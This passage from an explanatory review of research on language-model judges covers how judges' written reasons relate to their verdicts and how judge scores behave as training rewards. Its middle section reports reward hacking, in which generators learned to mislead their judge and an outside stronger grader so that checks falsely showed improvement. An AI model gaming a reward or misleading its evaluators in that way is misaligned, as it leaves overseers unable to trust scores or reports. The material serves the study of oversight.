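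For general questions, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. If an explanation shows that A wins on correctness and following instructions but doesn't mention the other two criteria, the worst case is that B wins both, which leaves A a margin of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Rescaling that margin to run from 0 to 1 gives a decision-support score of 0.6. If the explanation covers only correctness, the worst-case margin is −0.4 and the score is 0.3.

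The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each training pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3 8B. If all eight chose correctly, the team used the best- and worst-graded explanations as a preference pair. In RM-R1's training, the judge learned nothing from a pair it always got right, but here it still learns which explanation is better.

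Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of comparisons that a judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The pairs also gave the judge more training examples, so better explanations may not account for the whole gain. The judge's reasons also agreed more with experts' reasons, which it had never trained on. With the full method, the share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that one answer was more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1% but remained common.

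### Listing the evidence before deciding

Even a sound explanation may have little effect on the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this in fact-checking, where the judge doesn't choose a candidate but reads a claim with evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with 96% confidence. Xu calls a verdict overcommitted if it is "supports" or "refutes" when the label is "conflicting" or "insufficient".

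Xu first counted such verdicts under a standard set of instructions. In a follow-up experiment, each judge began by listing the evidence on both sides, in a separate call that didn't ask for a verdict. It then read the claim, the evidence and its list, and decided under the same instructions. In the table of verdict counts, the first three columns of numbers cover about 150 claims labelled "conflicting", and the last two cover about 100 claims with evidence on only one side, where "conflicting" is wrong.

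| Judge | Overcommitted without list | Corrected with list | Overcommitted with list | Wrongly "conflicting" without list | Wrongly "conflicting" with list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 | 27 | 9 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 | 37 | 18 | 13 |

At best, the list corrected just over half of a model's overcommitted verdicts. It corrected 24 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44, which would leave 20, but the model finished with 27, so at least seven were new. Mistral Small 4 had at least 19 new ones and ended up worse than before. GPT-5.6 Terra also applied "conflicting" to 11 more one-sided claims, so much of its apparent improvement came from using that label more freely. Some of the changes are probably noise, since gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22% of the claims when a different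 service hosted it.

The judges often decided against evidence they had just written down. In about two thirds of the overcommitted verdicts that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave after making a list, the list contained evidence for the other side, typically two items. For the other two judges, the figures were 47% and 35%. But a judge can reasonably decide that one side outweighs the other, and the labels are doubtful. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10, and they never both considered the same claim conflicting. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a list doesn't determine the verdict than that the verdicts were wrong.

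Xu also found that after gpt-oss-120b had written its ordinary reasoning, the probability of its verdict was never below 99.998%. In all 57 overcommitted cases, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely next tokens. The verdict was fixed by the end of the judge's prose, or perhaps before the prose began. A list of evidence still has to be weighed, and so does a comparison that names one flaw in each candidate. The sentence that says which flaw matters more may decide the choice, and it can be the least supported sentence in the explanation.

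### Changing the explanation or what the judge reads

The most direct test would be to replace a judge's explanation with one that favours the other candidate and count how many verdicts change. Paranjape and colleagues did something similar in 2021 with a separate model that wrote the explanations, and reversing the contrast removed only part of the explanations' benefit. *RFEval* (2026) applies the idea to general reasoning models by inserting reasoning that argues for a different answer. It counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agree and the inserted text affects the answer.

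Another method is to cut the reasoning short and force an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning models reach a point after which further text no longer affects the answer. If judges behave the same way, the last paragraphs of a long comparison may not affect the choice.

Tests on judges have usually changed the input instead. Sun and colleagues edited one candidate in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. After training, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that took account of the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9%, and the share that repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. For Qwen3 8B, the first share rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and the second fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. These results show that the trained judges' explanations depend on the candidates, but they don't establish that the verdicts depend on the explanations.

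Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels that should be irrelevant affect judges' verdicts. Five small open models compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other. The researchers first falsely labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as older software's, then corrected the labels without changing the summaries. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction. The rate was almost as high, at 76–82%, when they were told to consider accuracy, completeness and other criteria.

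A stricter procedure reduced the changes to 5–22%. The judge first wrote notes with quotations, couldn't alter them afterwards, and had to base its scores only on the notes. Judges using this procedure also declared more ties, which is correct for paraphrases. The extra ties can't fully explain the reduction, because the judges with criteria called 71–84% of unlabelled pairs ties and still changed most of their verdicts. The results have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that restricting what a judge may use can make its verdicts depend more on its written reasons.

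A judge can also contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) trained probes (small classifiers) on the internal activations of 50 judges giving direct verdicts. On LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer looks better, the verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. Much of that gap may reflect length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

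On JudgeBench's difficult questions, the probes scored 54.8%, almost the same as the verdicts averaged over both orders (54.5%). The judges seem to have had little hidden knowledge for the probes to recover, which fits the theory that written steps help by computing something new. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that finding information inside a judge doesn't show that the judge used it. Similarly, finding a reason in a judge's explanation doesn't show that the reason affected its verdict.

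### When a judge trains another model

Developers often use a judge's scores as the reward for training a generator. The judge's errors can do more harm here than in best-of-N selection, because the generator can learn to produce whatever earns a high score. The usual failure is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it should measure doesn't. SWAP avoids this risk by leaving its generator unchanged while training its discriminator.

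Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason in writing are better for training other models. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard in place of human preferences. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to output only a score. Others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small generators, and gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

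The generators eventually received nearly the top score from the judges that trained them. With score-only judges, the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell, which is reward hacking. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With explaining judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising.

The judges' agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set predicted these results poorly. The table gives agreement as 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

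| Judge | Agreement | Generators' gold-standard scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, explaining, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, explaining, copied reasoning first | 85.9 | Became high |
| 8B, explaining, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low |
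| 8B, explaining, copied reasoning first | 89.3 | Became high |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria had the highest agreement, but the generators trained with it still hacked the reward. The two four-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet training with them had opposite results. Explaining alone wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking, because judges that learned to reason without copying also led to it. Length also mattered, because judges that copied short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to more severe hacking than those that copied about 200 tokens. The best results came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

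In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b both supplied the reasoning that the judge learned to copy and graded the generator's outputs. The judge may learn gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards. If so, a generator that learns to exploit those weaknesses will also score well with gpt-oss-120b.

That appears to be what happened. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the high-scoring generators, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against this didn't solve the problem. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's, the small generator scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

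Comparing candidates during training didn't prevent this either. In a smaller experiment, an explaining judge that compared two answers agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs, while a direct judge agreed on 90.0%. Training with the direct judge again led to reward hacking. Training with the explaining judge produced a generator that misled GPT-4.1 even more successfully, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. Training with pairwise judges also took about six times as long.

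The stronger model scored the generator's outputs lower when a score-only judge failed, which made that failure detectable, but higher when the explaining judge failed. Checking the generator with a stronger judge is a common safeguard, but in the second case it would have suggested that the generator was improving.

This also affects how much to trust other downstream results. Wang and colleagues trained a generator with each of their 30-billion-parameter judges. The generator trained with the judge rewarded for reasons as well as verdicts scored higher on Arena-Hard's creative writing, 69.1% compared with 62.0%, and showed a small, uncertain gain on hard prompts. *R-Align* (2026) similarly reports that generators tended to be worse when their judges often chose correctly for flawed reasons. Better reasons may well make a judge harder to exploit, but a high score from a language model is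 weak evidence of that unless people also read the outputs.

### What an overseer can learn from the comparisons

Explanations are most useful to a person overseeing a judge when they make specific claims. When a judge compares ads, for example, the overseer can check the claim "Answer A is over 100 characters" in seconds, even if they couldn't have written a better ad. If the claim is false, they have found an error that a score would not have revealed. Reading several explanations can also show which criteria the judge favours, such as emoji over accuracy.

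Explanations can also help a reader predict a model's behaviour. In one test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 acted as the reader and predicted a model's answers to altered questions, but could decline to guess. On three sets of questions written by language models, explanations by GPT-3.5 raised the share of correct predictions by 11 to 14 percentage points. Most of the gain came from guessing more often. When GPT-4.1 guessed, its accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. The test used general questions, not judging tasks, and human readers may behave differently.

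Reading the comparison is much less useful for finding what the judge left out. It may not mention an error that both candidates share, like the missing solutions in SWAP's quadratic example, or something that changed the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges consistently favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as a language model's. Both that paper and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measure how often the written reason mentions the label and how often swapping labels changes the verdict. An overseer who reads only the reasons cannot calculate how often swapping labels changes the verdict.

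An overseer can test whether an error cited in an explanation affected the judge's choice by correcting the error and asking for a new verdict. Swapping the candidates' positions or labels tests for influences that the judge doesn't mention. Each test needs repeated calls, since verdicts can also change by chance.

When a judge is training a generator, the overseer has to read the generator's outputs as well as the judge's comparisons, because a misled judge can write a fluent comparison that favours a bad answer and may repeat that answer's false description of itself. Liu and colleagues could find the problem by hand because it appeared throughout their sample. If a trick appeared in only 1% of outputs, an overseer would need to read about 300 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and would still have to recognise it.
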